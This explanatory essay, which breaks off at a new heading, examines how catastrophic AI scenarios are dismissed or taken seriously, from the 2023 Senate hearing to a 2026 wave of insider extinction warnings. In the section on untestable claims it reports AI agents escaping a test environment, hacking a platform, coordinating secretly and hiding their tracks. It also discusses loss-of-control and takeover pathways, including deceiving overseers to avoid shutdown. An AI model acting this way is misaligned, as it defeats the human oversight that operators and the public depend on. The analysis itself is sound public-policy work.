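# How extreme scenarios are judged in the public debate about AI: dismissal and serious treatment of catastrophic harm

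## What does it mean to dismiss a catastrophic AI scenario?

A catastrophic scenario is an imagined course of events in which a very large number of people die or are permanently subjugated. Such scenarios are common in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). In some, AI systems escape human control and kill everyone. In others, the people who control AI kill a population they no longer need. Listeners often decide whether a scenario is a real risk or an exaggeration for effect before they have worked out what the speaker was claiming.

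One such decision comes from a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the session, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted to Altman his statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, called that effect his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was and whether he shared the concern.

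Altman talked about jobs and said he expected a significant impact. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and predicted that better jobs would follow. Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about retraining. The third witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, also discussed jobs, but added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, he did not mention extinction, but said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

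Blumenthal read out a sentence from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post Altman published in 2015. The post is clearly about human extinction, not jobs, and does not mention employment. Altman wrote that a machine would not have to be evil to "kill us all". He thought it more likely that the machine would be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria ill.

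Blumenthal may have misunderstood, been polite, or wanted to get back to the subject of his opening remarks; we can't tell from the transcript. Either way, a claim about everyone dying had become a claim about the labour market without anyone arguing against the original. Blumenthal did not always avoid the subject of extinction, however. Ten weeks later, at a July 2023 hearing, he named the dangers as "not just extinction but loss of jobs", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In September 2025 he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill under which the Department of Energy would help Congress judge whether AI could pose "existential threats to humanity".

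### Who acts, why, and how many die

Four kinds of scenario come up in the debate, and an argument against one of them may have no force against another.

| Scenario | Who acts | Motive | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems that people cannot stop | A goal that people did not intend; no hatred required | Up to everyone |
| Misuse by a small group | Attackers who use AI to make or deliver a weapon | Ideology, revenge, a wish to destroy | From a handful to many millions, or everyone in the worst versions |
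| Elimination | People who control powerful, obedient AI | To be rid of a population they no longer need | One population, or nearly everyone outside the group |
| Neglect | Nobody in particular | None | Possibly very many, over years |

"Loss of control" can mean very different things. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it includes an AI system behaving contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary software problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a finer scale, based on how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both counts, "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can interrupt it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Extinction belongs in the strict category. If a speaker means extinction and a listener is thinking of a chatbot that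 ignores instructions, they will agree that loss of control is a risk but mean different things by it.

Scenarios also differ in how control is lost. In active loss of control, AI systems work around or against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because competitors are doing so or because they trust the machine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also distinguishes a quick, open takeover from a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends in a trigger point. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires both the capabilities and a propensity to use them against human intentions. A person could supply that propensity by instructing a system to undermine control, whether from malice or from a belief that humans should have less of it.

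In a misuse scenario, people use AI to cause the catastrophe, so the AI does not have to rebel. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that AI could enable many more actors to misuse biology. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes such attacks as intentional human acts in which AI makes particular steps easier. Chin cites the 2001 anthrax attack as a precedent. That attack killed five people and infected 17 others, while Chin's definition of catastrophic risk gives several million deaths as an example, so the scenario depends on AI making up most of the difference.

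In the elimination scenario, which has forerunners in science fiction, the killers control the AI system themselves. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts cases of concentrated power partly by whether the actor has authority to use the capability in that way. A terrorist who tricks a chatbot has no such authority, but a government running its own AI may have written the rules for its use. Chin's measures against intentional harm include checking customers and detecting malicious use, which do little to stop someone who owns the system.

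The number of survivors also affects how people classify this scenario. *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (YonatanK, 2025) asked readers of the forum LessWrong to take seriously the risk that a small group with obedient AI wipes out most of humanity but spares itself. Seth Herd, a commenter, agreed that people neglect this risk but would call it existential only "for me and everyone I know", because the survivors would probably rebuild and their future might hold more joy than suffering. This follows standard usage, such as Chin's definition of existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Several billion people could die without meeting that definition, so listeners who hear that elimination is "not an existential risk" cannot infer their own chances of survival. YonatanK replied to another commenter that most people care a great deal about being killed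 together with their friends and relatives, whatever happens to later generations.

Chin describes a pathway of neglect in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles starts from Blumenthal's remark, which people on Twitter had mocked, and asks whether job loss and extinction are really such separate risks. The argument draws on "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. If people do little of the work, they lose their influence over the economy, and an economy that runs mainly for AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep humans alive. For this to happen, AI must outperform people at most cognitive tasks, businesses must actually automate most valuable work, and humans must fail to keep high-level control. jesswhittles calls all three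 conditions debatable.

Blumenthal's reading of Altman is still wrong, because Altman's post describes a machine that kills people while pursuing a goal. But "only jobs" is not necessarily the milder claim. In some cases, job loss is also hard to separate from elimination. If the owners of an automated economy could feed everyone cheaply and chose not to, many people would call the result killing.

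### Four claims and four dismissals

Someone who describes one of these scenarios may be claiming that it is possible, that it is probable, that it deserves action now, or only that it illustrates a danger.

The same person can make claims about both the possibility and the probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has said it is "conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase", which is a claim about possibility. Senator Bernie Sanders repeated those words in December 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. Hinton has also made a claim about probability, putting the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). A critic can fairly answer the first remark by saying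 that anything is conceivable, but that reply doesn't address the 10% to 20% estimate.

People can call for action on a catastrophic risk without estimating its probability. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that called extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. Sanders made a similar argument in the December speech. According to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, he accepts that critics might turn out to be right about AI developing safely, but still prefers precautions.

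A scenario can also be a rhetorical extreme, put forward to make a point or stir feeling, with no claim that it is likely enough to act on. Tone doesn't reliably show whether a scenario is meant this way. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes Altman telling a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, but in the same interview Altman said that, as president, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Fiction can also illustrate a serious claim. Chin's pathway for a sudden loss of control comes from a story in which an AI uses bioweapons and drones, and Chin grants that some readers may find the exact route unrealistic. A critic who shows that the drones would fail has ruled out only one of the routes the claim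 covers.

Each claim has a dismissal that meets it:

- **Impossible.** The listener holds that some necessary step cannot happen. Altman's 2015 post complains about people who accept that superhuman machines would be very dangerous but think nobody will ever build one.
- **Too improbable.** The LessWrong commenter Mitchell_Porter took this line on elimination. Porter did not deny that a great power might gain the means to depopulate the world, but expected its leaders to disarm their rivals instead.
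- **Irrelevant to action.** The listener may grant that the scenario is possible, or even likely, and still say that it is too far off, that nothing would help, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.
- **Insincere.** The speaker does not believe it, or says it for gain. President Donald Trump called fears of AI wiping out humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*. That month Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group supporting Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for government regulation "naked political activism" in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

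Dismissing a catastrophic AI scenario can mean claiming that it is impossible, that it is too improbable, that it does not warrant action, or that the people warning of it are insincere. A sound proof that the scenario is impossible would also settle whether it is probable and whether to act on it, though such proofs are hard to find. Calling it too improbable does not deny that it is possible, and settles whether to act only when combined with a view of how bad the outcome would be and what prevention would require. Showing that a speaker is insincere settles none of these questions, since a lobbyist can exaggerate a danger that exists, but it is a reason to discount claims that rest on the speaker's word alone.

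Blumenthal's reply to Altman most resembles the charge of insincerity, but without the accusation. Blumenthal treated Altman's words as rhetorical exaggeration and supplied a milder meaning on his behalf. To correct him, Altman would have had to interrupt a friendly exchange and insist on the more alarming meaning, which he did not do.

People can easily misunderstand each other when they discuss catastrophic scenarios, as this invented exchange shows. Ruth tells her neighbour Tom that a company with obedient AI and a fleet of armed robots could kill off a city it had no use for, and that the law should forbid companies to own such fleets. Tom says that no executive he has heard of wants to kill a city. Ruth asks whether he can rule it out. He says he can't, but he can't rule out a meteorite hitting the garage either. By now Ruth thinks Tom is naive about power, and Tom thinks Ruth is predicting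 a massacre. Ruth had argued for a law, but Tom responded as if she had said the killing was likely. She then asked only whether it was possible, which Tom had to concede but which did little to support the law. Neither of them said how likely the killing would have to be before the law was worth passing.

### The arithmetic they needed

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable cases. If 3 of 200 dams failed within fifty years, the base rate is 1.5%.

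The set of cases is called the reference class, and the base rate depends on which one someone chooses. If 20 of those 200 dams are earth dams and 2 of the 20 failed, the base rate for an earth dam is 10%. Tom was in effect counting companies, which seldom destroy cities, while Ruth was thinking of armed rulers. They could have agreed on every historical fact and still reached different estimates.

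A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) by a certain date, and a 20% chance of extinction if they do. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. One person may quote the 20% and another the 10% without disagreeing. A low risk from today's models is also compatible with a high overall estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports one such case, a September 2026 warning by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger about future systems.

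Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives, and otherwise none, is an expected loss of 80 million lives. A 10% chance of losing 100 million is an expected loss of 10 million. This helps make sense of Altman's sentence. The 2015 post says that other threats, such as an engineered virus, are more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. The "probably" in "probably the greatest threat" applies to the ranking, and a threat can rank first on expected loss and still be quite unlikely to happen.

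## Do the usual grounds for dismissing extinction warnings hold?

The subject that Altman did not take up at the 2023 hearing became front-page news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", that senior people admit this fear in private but choose milder words for the press, and that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

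Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In the same post, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Coxon also distinguished current models from future ones on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said current models could damage infrastructure by hacking but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction.

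Other researchers backed them. Samuel Marks, who works on AI oversight at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe extinction could come within a few years and that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives*. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

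When the BBC asked current and former employees of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, some laughed, with replies such as "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. One former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and then founded a company for AI safety research, attributed the laughter to familiarity. He said AI workers had talked about the idea for years and had not woken up the week before thinking that AI would kill everyone. That familiarity might explain why Coxon's thread bored them, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

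Gary Marcus, the witness who had noticed Altman's silence in 2023, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting. Josh Marshall, who quoted Marcus in Talking Points Memo, criticised left-leaning commentators for answering "I don't buy it" by reflex. He was also scathing about the researchers' habit of putting numbers on the risk of extinction, and thought extinction was an unhelpful way to look at AI even if the risk was real. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith but rejected almost everything else about the episode.

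President Trump also denied that the warnings were made in good faith. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of AI with warnings about climate change, as RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him grouping it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. None of these remarks is an argument about AI itself. Trump also described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with calling the risk a hoax.

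Coxon's thread claims both that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone and that it really could. Coxon is a good witness to the first claim, but the BBC's respondents show that he stated it too broadly. So does a July 2026 petition asking the US government to help pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that the petition's nearly 1,400 signatories were 8–10% of the leading labs' staff, in a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. People who didn't sign may have been worried too, but a tenth of the staff is not "the people building AI". Coxon's belief is evidence for the second claim only to the extent that he is honest and in a position to know.

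### Marketing

The most common objection is that extinction warnings sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors paying for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat to civilisation. The linguist Emily Bender had made a similar complaint in May, calling such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign against AI, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism of a technology that also advertises it.

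Anyone who holds shares in an AI company has a reason to make its product sound important. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Anthropic later raised $81 billion and reached a valuation of about $1.76 trillion, according to Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers*.

Coxon held no Anthropic equity because he left two months before his would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He could still gain attention, and perhaps a career as a critic. The Daily Wire also notes that he had been at Anthropic for five months at most, so he had not witnessed years of the company's private deliberations. But if he was advertising Anthropic, he was doing so for free, while leaving the company and accusing it of gambling with people's lives.

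*New York Times* reporters saw an internal Anthropic chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying" and another that he had taken "the group chat public", according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Employees have little reason to advertise to their colleagues, so the messages are good evidence that a number of them were sincere, though not of how carefully anyone had thought about the risk.

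The warnings do not always help sales, either. George Arison, chief executive of the dating app Grindr, suggested to the BBC that Anthropic's people might be trying to "gin up more investor support". Yet he had reacted to their comments by telling some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology, as MyJoyOnline's *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley* reports. Down To Earth describes AI executives softening their predictions of mass unemployment as the share sales approached, and attributes this to the demands of the market. It would be odd to soften frightening predictions just before a share sale if they reliably raised a company's price. However, warnings of extinction may sell better than warnings of unemployment, because customers can picture themselves losing a job.

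Anthropic's prospectus is harder to interpret. It devotes 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one that AI could pose an existential threat, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so a claim made there deserves more weight than one in a post on X. But fear of lawsuits also leads companies to list every risk their lawyers can think of, so the warning is probably better evidence of legal caution than of danger.

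Even if the marketing theory is entirely right, it shows only that insiders' warnings are not evidence of danger, which is less than people expect it to show. Suppose a listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 5% before hearing any warning. If insiders would sound the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, hearing the alarm should raise the listener's estimate to about 14%. If they would sound it 90% of the time in either case, because alarms are good for business, the estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall.

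Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, argue roughly that the executives may be serving themselves, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Serazio also grants that a warning can be both true and good advertising. He says the sales effect may be unintentional, in which case the objection is no longer about honesty.

Some people who say there is nothing to worry about also have a financial interest in AI. Jensen Huang, who has called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Trump's 2026 financial disclosures list purchases of shares in several technology companies with AI projects, according to The New Republic. If such an interest disqualifies Anthropic's researchers, it also disqualifies Huang and Trump, so the listener has to assess the arguments.

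Critics also disagree about the motive. Some accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation that would shut out competitors and leave the market to it and OpenAI. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and took the oddity as a sign of a hoax. Regulation might enrich Anthropic or bankrupt it, but the same law can hardly do both. If an observer would infer bad faith in either case, the companies' behaviour is little evidence of it.

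Self-selection is a better reason than lying to discount what Anthropic's employees say. People who fear AI are drawn to a company known for safety work. Coxon moved there from OpenAI for that reason, according to The Daily Wire. Some of the staff's agreement therefore predates their hiring, and a hundred worried employees count as fewer than a hundred independent opinions. Marks's remark about seniority has a similar problem. Senior people know more about the technology, but they have also spent longer among others who worry about it and usually own more of the company's shares.

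The marketing objection has almost no force against the elimination scenario, because no company obviously benefits from telling customers that its owners might one day kill them.

### Distraction from present harms

Ball's main complaint is that extinction warnings leave out fraud, the generation of child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes, which are all happening now and need laws now. He cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who worries that talk of existential threats hides such harms, whether or not anyone intends it to. Marshall adds damage to scientific collaboration, a concern of the mathematician Terence Tao, and remarks that everything looks small compared with human extinction.

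In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the complaint as a philosophical argument, the Distraction Argument, and evaluate it alongside two others that circulate in the press. According to the Argument from Human Frailty, the danger lies in human weakness and misuse rather than in the machines. The Checkpoints for Intervention argument relies on people having many chances to step in before a disaster is complete.

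The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms depends on three claims: that talk of extinction actually draws attention or money away from those harms, that the attention was worth more there, and that the remedy is to talk less about extinction rather than more about present harms such as fraud. Even if all three are true, the conclusion is about how to divide attention, not how probable extinction is. Someone who thought the probability high could use the same reasoning to argue that copyright disputes distract from preventing extinction.

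The first step is an empirical claim, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The experiments were preregistered, so the hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others headlines about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

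Reading catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation. This counts against the argument that worry about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, at least in the short run. Participants also worried considerably more about the immediate harms than about the existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

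This is the best evidence on the question, but it measures what individuals report after reading a few headlines. A legislature has time for a limited number of hearings, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence cannot spend the same money on victims of fraud. Extinction warnings could distract all of these institutions without the effect showing up in a survey. The public was also exposed to much more than a few headlines in September 2026. Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views by the day after he posted it.

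Still, the remedies overlap more than the argument implies. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports on security experts who thought the incidents already on record were reason enough for tighter oversight, even without the risk of extinction. According to Mesazhi, more than 100 people in the AI field signed a letter after the warnings, asking that outside evaluators be genuinely independent of the companies. If an independent evaluator finds that a model can break into a hospital's computers, that finding is useful both to people worried about ransomware and to people worried about extinction. Where the remedies differ, as with a ban on superintelligence and a law on deepfakes, a legislature does have to decide which comes first.

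### Science fiction and untestable claims

Trump described the danger as robots "marching into our Cities". Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society whom Ball quotes, thinks such stories get huge coverage because they tap into very old fears.

Devlin may well be right about the coverage, though the indifferent machine Altman describes is unlike a typical film villain. But a resemblance to fiction is evidence about where an idea came from or why it spread, and little evidence about whether it is true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, decades before they were built. Most things in novels never happen, so a scenario merely borrowed from a film is no more credible for it, but resembling a film is no reason to discount a scenario that someone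 reached another way.

The more serious complaint is that nobody can test the claim. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting close to danger. He also argued that the fear is a kind of superstition, since AI is not alive and doesn't want anything.

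Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) offer a way of taking such arguments apart. For *Why They Disagree*, they analysed debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, where Andreessen was a guest, and used several language models to sort the speakers' reasoning into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Sorted like this, Andreessen's case runs as follows:

- **Definition:** AI is mathematics and code running on computers. It is not a living thing.
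- **Fact:** People build it, own it and control it.
- **Cause:** The drive to survive and dominate comes from evolution, and AI did not evolve.
- **Conclusion:** AI will not develop motives of its own and decide to kill people.

The definition is true but gives little reason to dismiss the danger Altman described. That danger requires a system that pursues some goal effectively, whether or not the system is alive. A chess program, for example, is code and doesn't want anything in the way an animal wants food, but it still captures its opponent's queen.

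Most of the dispute is about the causal premise. Evolution is one process that produces goal-directed behaviour, and training might be another. Truong and colleagues find that disagreement about extinction comes down mainly to whether a complex system does what its designers put into it or develops behaviour that nobody designed. They find little disagreement about moral values, and Andreessen and Coxon both want people to live.

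Evidence can bear on that premise, which weakens the view that the whole subject is untestable. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to NDTV, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 that had coordinated in secret, and that many had tried to cover their tracks, though nobody had designed them to do so.

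Ball reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead sees the incident as a case of poor security. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had mistakenly left a route to the internet open. The operators could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been watching. Ball objects to describing an AI as having "gone rogue" because it excuses the company.

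Both accounts can be true. The incident is evidence against the claim that AI does only what its designers put there, so it weakens Andreessen's causal premise. It does not show that people could not have stopped the agents. Loss of control is graded as deviation, bounded or strict. The incident was at most bounded, while extinction would require strict loss of control. Andreessen's factual premise, that people control AI, therefore still describes July 2026, but applying it to superintelligence assumes what he was trying to prove.

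No experiment can test the last step of the loss-of-control scenario, in which superintelligence kills everyone. Nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause global famine, can't be tested as a whole either, so scientists test its parts, such as how much soot a fire makes, how high it rises, and how crops respond to cold. The parts of the loss-of-control scenario include whether models deceive their testers, whether they resist correction, and how much they speed up their own development. A critic who wants tests can ask for these, and should say in advance which results would be worrying.

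Andreessen's criticism is stronger when applied to the people making the warnings, who often word them so that no outcome could count against them. If everyone is alive on 1 January 2031, the warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" will still be defensible, because it was only about what could happen. Coxon was more specific when he told *The Wall Street Journal* that, on the most aggressive scenarios, things might be out of control by the end of 2027. If AI is still doing roughly what people tell it at that point, his view of how fast things are moving should lose credibility. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings impossible to validate and reckless to ignore. Whether a person may act on a claim that can't be validated depends on who carries the burden of proof, which is a separate argument.

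Andreessen's argument gives no reason to doubt the elimination scenario. If people own AI and control it completely, and it has no motives of its own, then it will do whatever its owners want, which is what the scenario assumes.

### Earlier prophecies of doom

On 21 September, Trump also attributed the warnings to the same people who had said before that everyone would be dead, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* considers earlier predictions of catastrophe too. Its author grew up practising for nuclear war under a school desk, heard warnings about nuclear winter in the 1980s and then about climate change, and is still alive, but concludes that so many failed prophecies do not justify casually dismissing the next one.

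Our survival since 1945 is strong evidence against a high annual risk of a war that ends humanity, but weak evidence against a lower risk that would still be serious. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of surviving 80 years would have been 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been about 45%, so our survival hardly counts against a risk of that size. Over a century, a 1% annual risk adds up to about 63%.

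Humanity's record of survival is also subject to what philosophers call an observation selection effect, because any generation that looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether it was safe or lucky. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the record as evidence of safety. Some hold that survivors can learn almost nothing from having survived. Others hold that survival should still count for something, because it is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. The problem is smaller for disasters that leave many survivors, since we would know if AI or anything else had often killed a tenth of humanity.

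However, none of this arithmetic is about AI. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, but nobody has built a superintelligence yet. If the danger begins when somebody builds a system far more capable than people, our survival before then is not evidence against it. Coxon and Hubinger both said that present models would not kill everyone, so humanity's survival so far matches what they predicted.

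Past predictions can be evidence about the people who made them. The argument that the same people were wrong before would be a good one if it were true, but a forecaster who overestimated climate change has no obvious connection with a mathematician who trains language models. People also easily remember warnings as more extreme than they were. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, has never forecast human extinction within a decade or two. And a person who gives a 20% chance of disaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the warning will look mistaken afterwards.

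Jones's comparison with the technology industry's own predictions is fairer. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and Elon Musk said fifteen years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten. These were promises, but they came from the same culture and suggest that its members underestimate how long things take. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer had the same kind of inside view as Hubinger and was wrong about the very process that worries him.

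There is a case for discounting the dates insiders predict, but less of one for discounting the direction. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Eleven years later, about 1,200 agents were conspiring against their testers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that people had been saying similar things to Coxon for years. Repeating a warning adds no evidence, but it doesn't mean the earlier warnings were wrong. A 2023 warning about the next decade still has years to run, and in the Aesop fable that Jones's title borrows, a real wolf comes after the false alarms.

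### No mechanism

When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario that could lead to extinction, he cited the Hugging Face hack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more, since anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge. Fortune (2026) also criticised the lack of specifics. Elsewhere, Coxon did mention agents that might make and use biological weapons, but he did not explain how. Marshall paraphrases Marcus as saying that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting.

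This objection deserves more respect than the others because it is about the claim, not the speaker. Someone who says a bridge will fall should be able to point to a weak part.

The usual reply is an analogy with chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and anyone who could name those moves would play as well as the grandmaster. The American Conservative makes the same point by reminding readers that they are not the superintelligence doing the planning. The reply is sound as far as it goes, because it shows that being unable to say how a much cleverer opponent would win is weak evidence of safety.

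But the chess analogy could be used to excuse almost anything. Chess has fixed rules, and we know from millions of past games that grandmasters beat beginners. There are no known rules by which the cleverer side would always succeed in killing 8 billion people. It would have to do so in the physical world, where factories take time to build, and where people live on every continent and notice when their neighbours die. Greater intelligence may make it possible to get round some of these obstacles, but the analogy doesn't show which ones.

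In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could use nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate interference with the climate to kill everyone, rather than a great many people.

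The sceptical part of their answer is that extinction is extremely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, dispersed and adaptable. Even a nuclear war that used the world's existing weapons would probably leave survivors. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have it as an objective and control the physical systems that pose the threat. It would also need to be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and to keep running after the people who maintain it were gone. They also expected such a threat to take time to develop, which would give people a chance to notice and respond.

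They could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of the three cases, but they also could not rule it out for disease and climate. They recommended measures that would also reduce lesser catastrophes, since such measures would be worth having even if extinction turned out to be impossible.

Both camps can quote this report, and each tends to quote only the half that supports its view. The findings count against the claim that nobody has described a mechanism for extinction, because three researchers described several and found that not all of them fail. They also count against the assumption that extinction follows automatically once AI is clever enough. The researchers examined dangers that people already understand, so they would have missed any route that no one has thought of. On the other hand, failing to rule something out is a weak finding, compatible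 with a probability of one in ten or one in ten million, and the researchers did not estimate one.

RAND's conditions also raise a problem for the argument that an AI could cause human extinction through indifference. A system that harms people as a side effect of another project may well kill many of them, but to kill the last scattered groups it would have to persist or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Proponents can coherently answer that a superintelligence might make the planet uninhabitable by covering it with its own industry, or might remove people on purpose because they could interfere. They would then need to explain how the AI acquires that industry, and saying that it would be very clever only begins to explain this.

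For AI under human control, the same conditions are much easier to meet. The owners supply the objective and may already have authority over the weapons and the factories. They can keep as many people alive as they need to maintain the machines, and because they want to remove one population and not the species, they don't have to track down every last survivor. Any reassurance the RAND report offers about a machine that turns on humanity therefore does not carry over to the elimination scenario.

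## Where does the scenario of elites eliminating an unneeded population come from?

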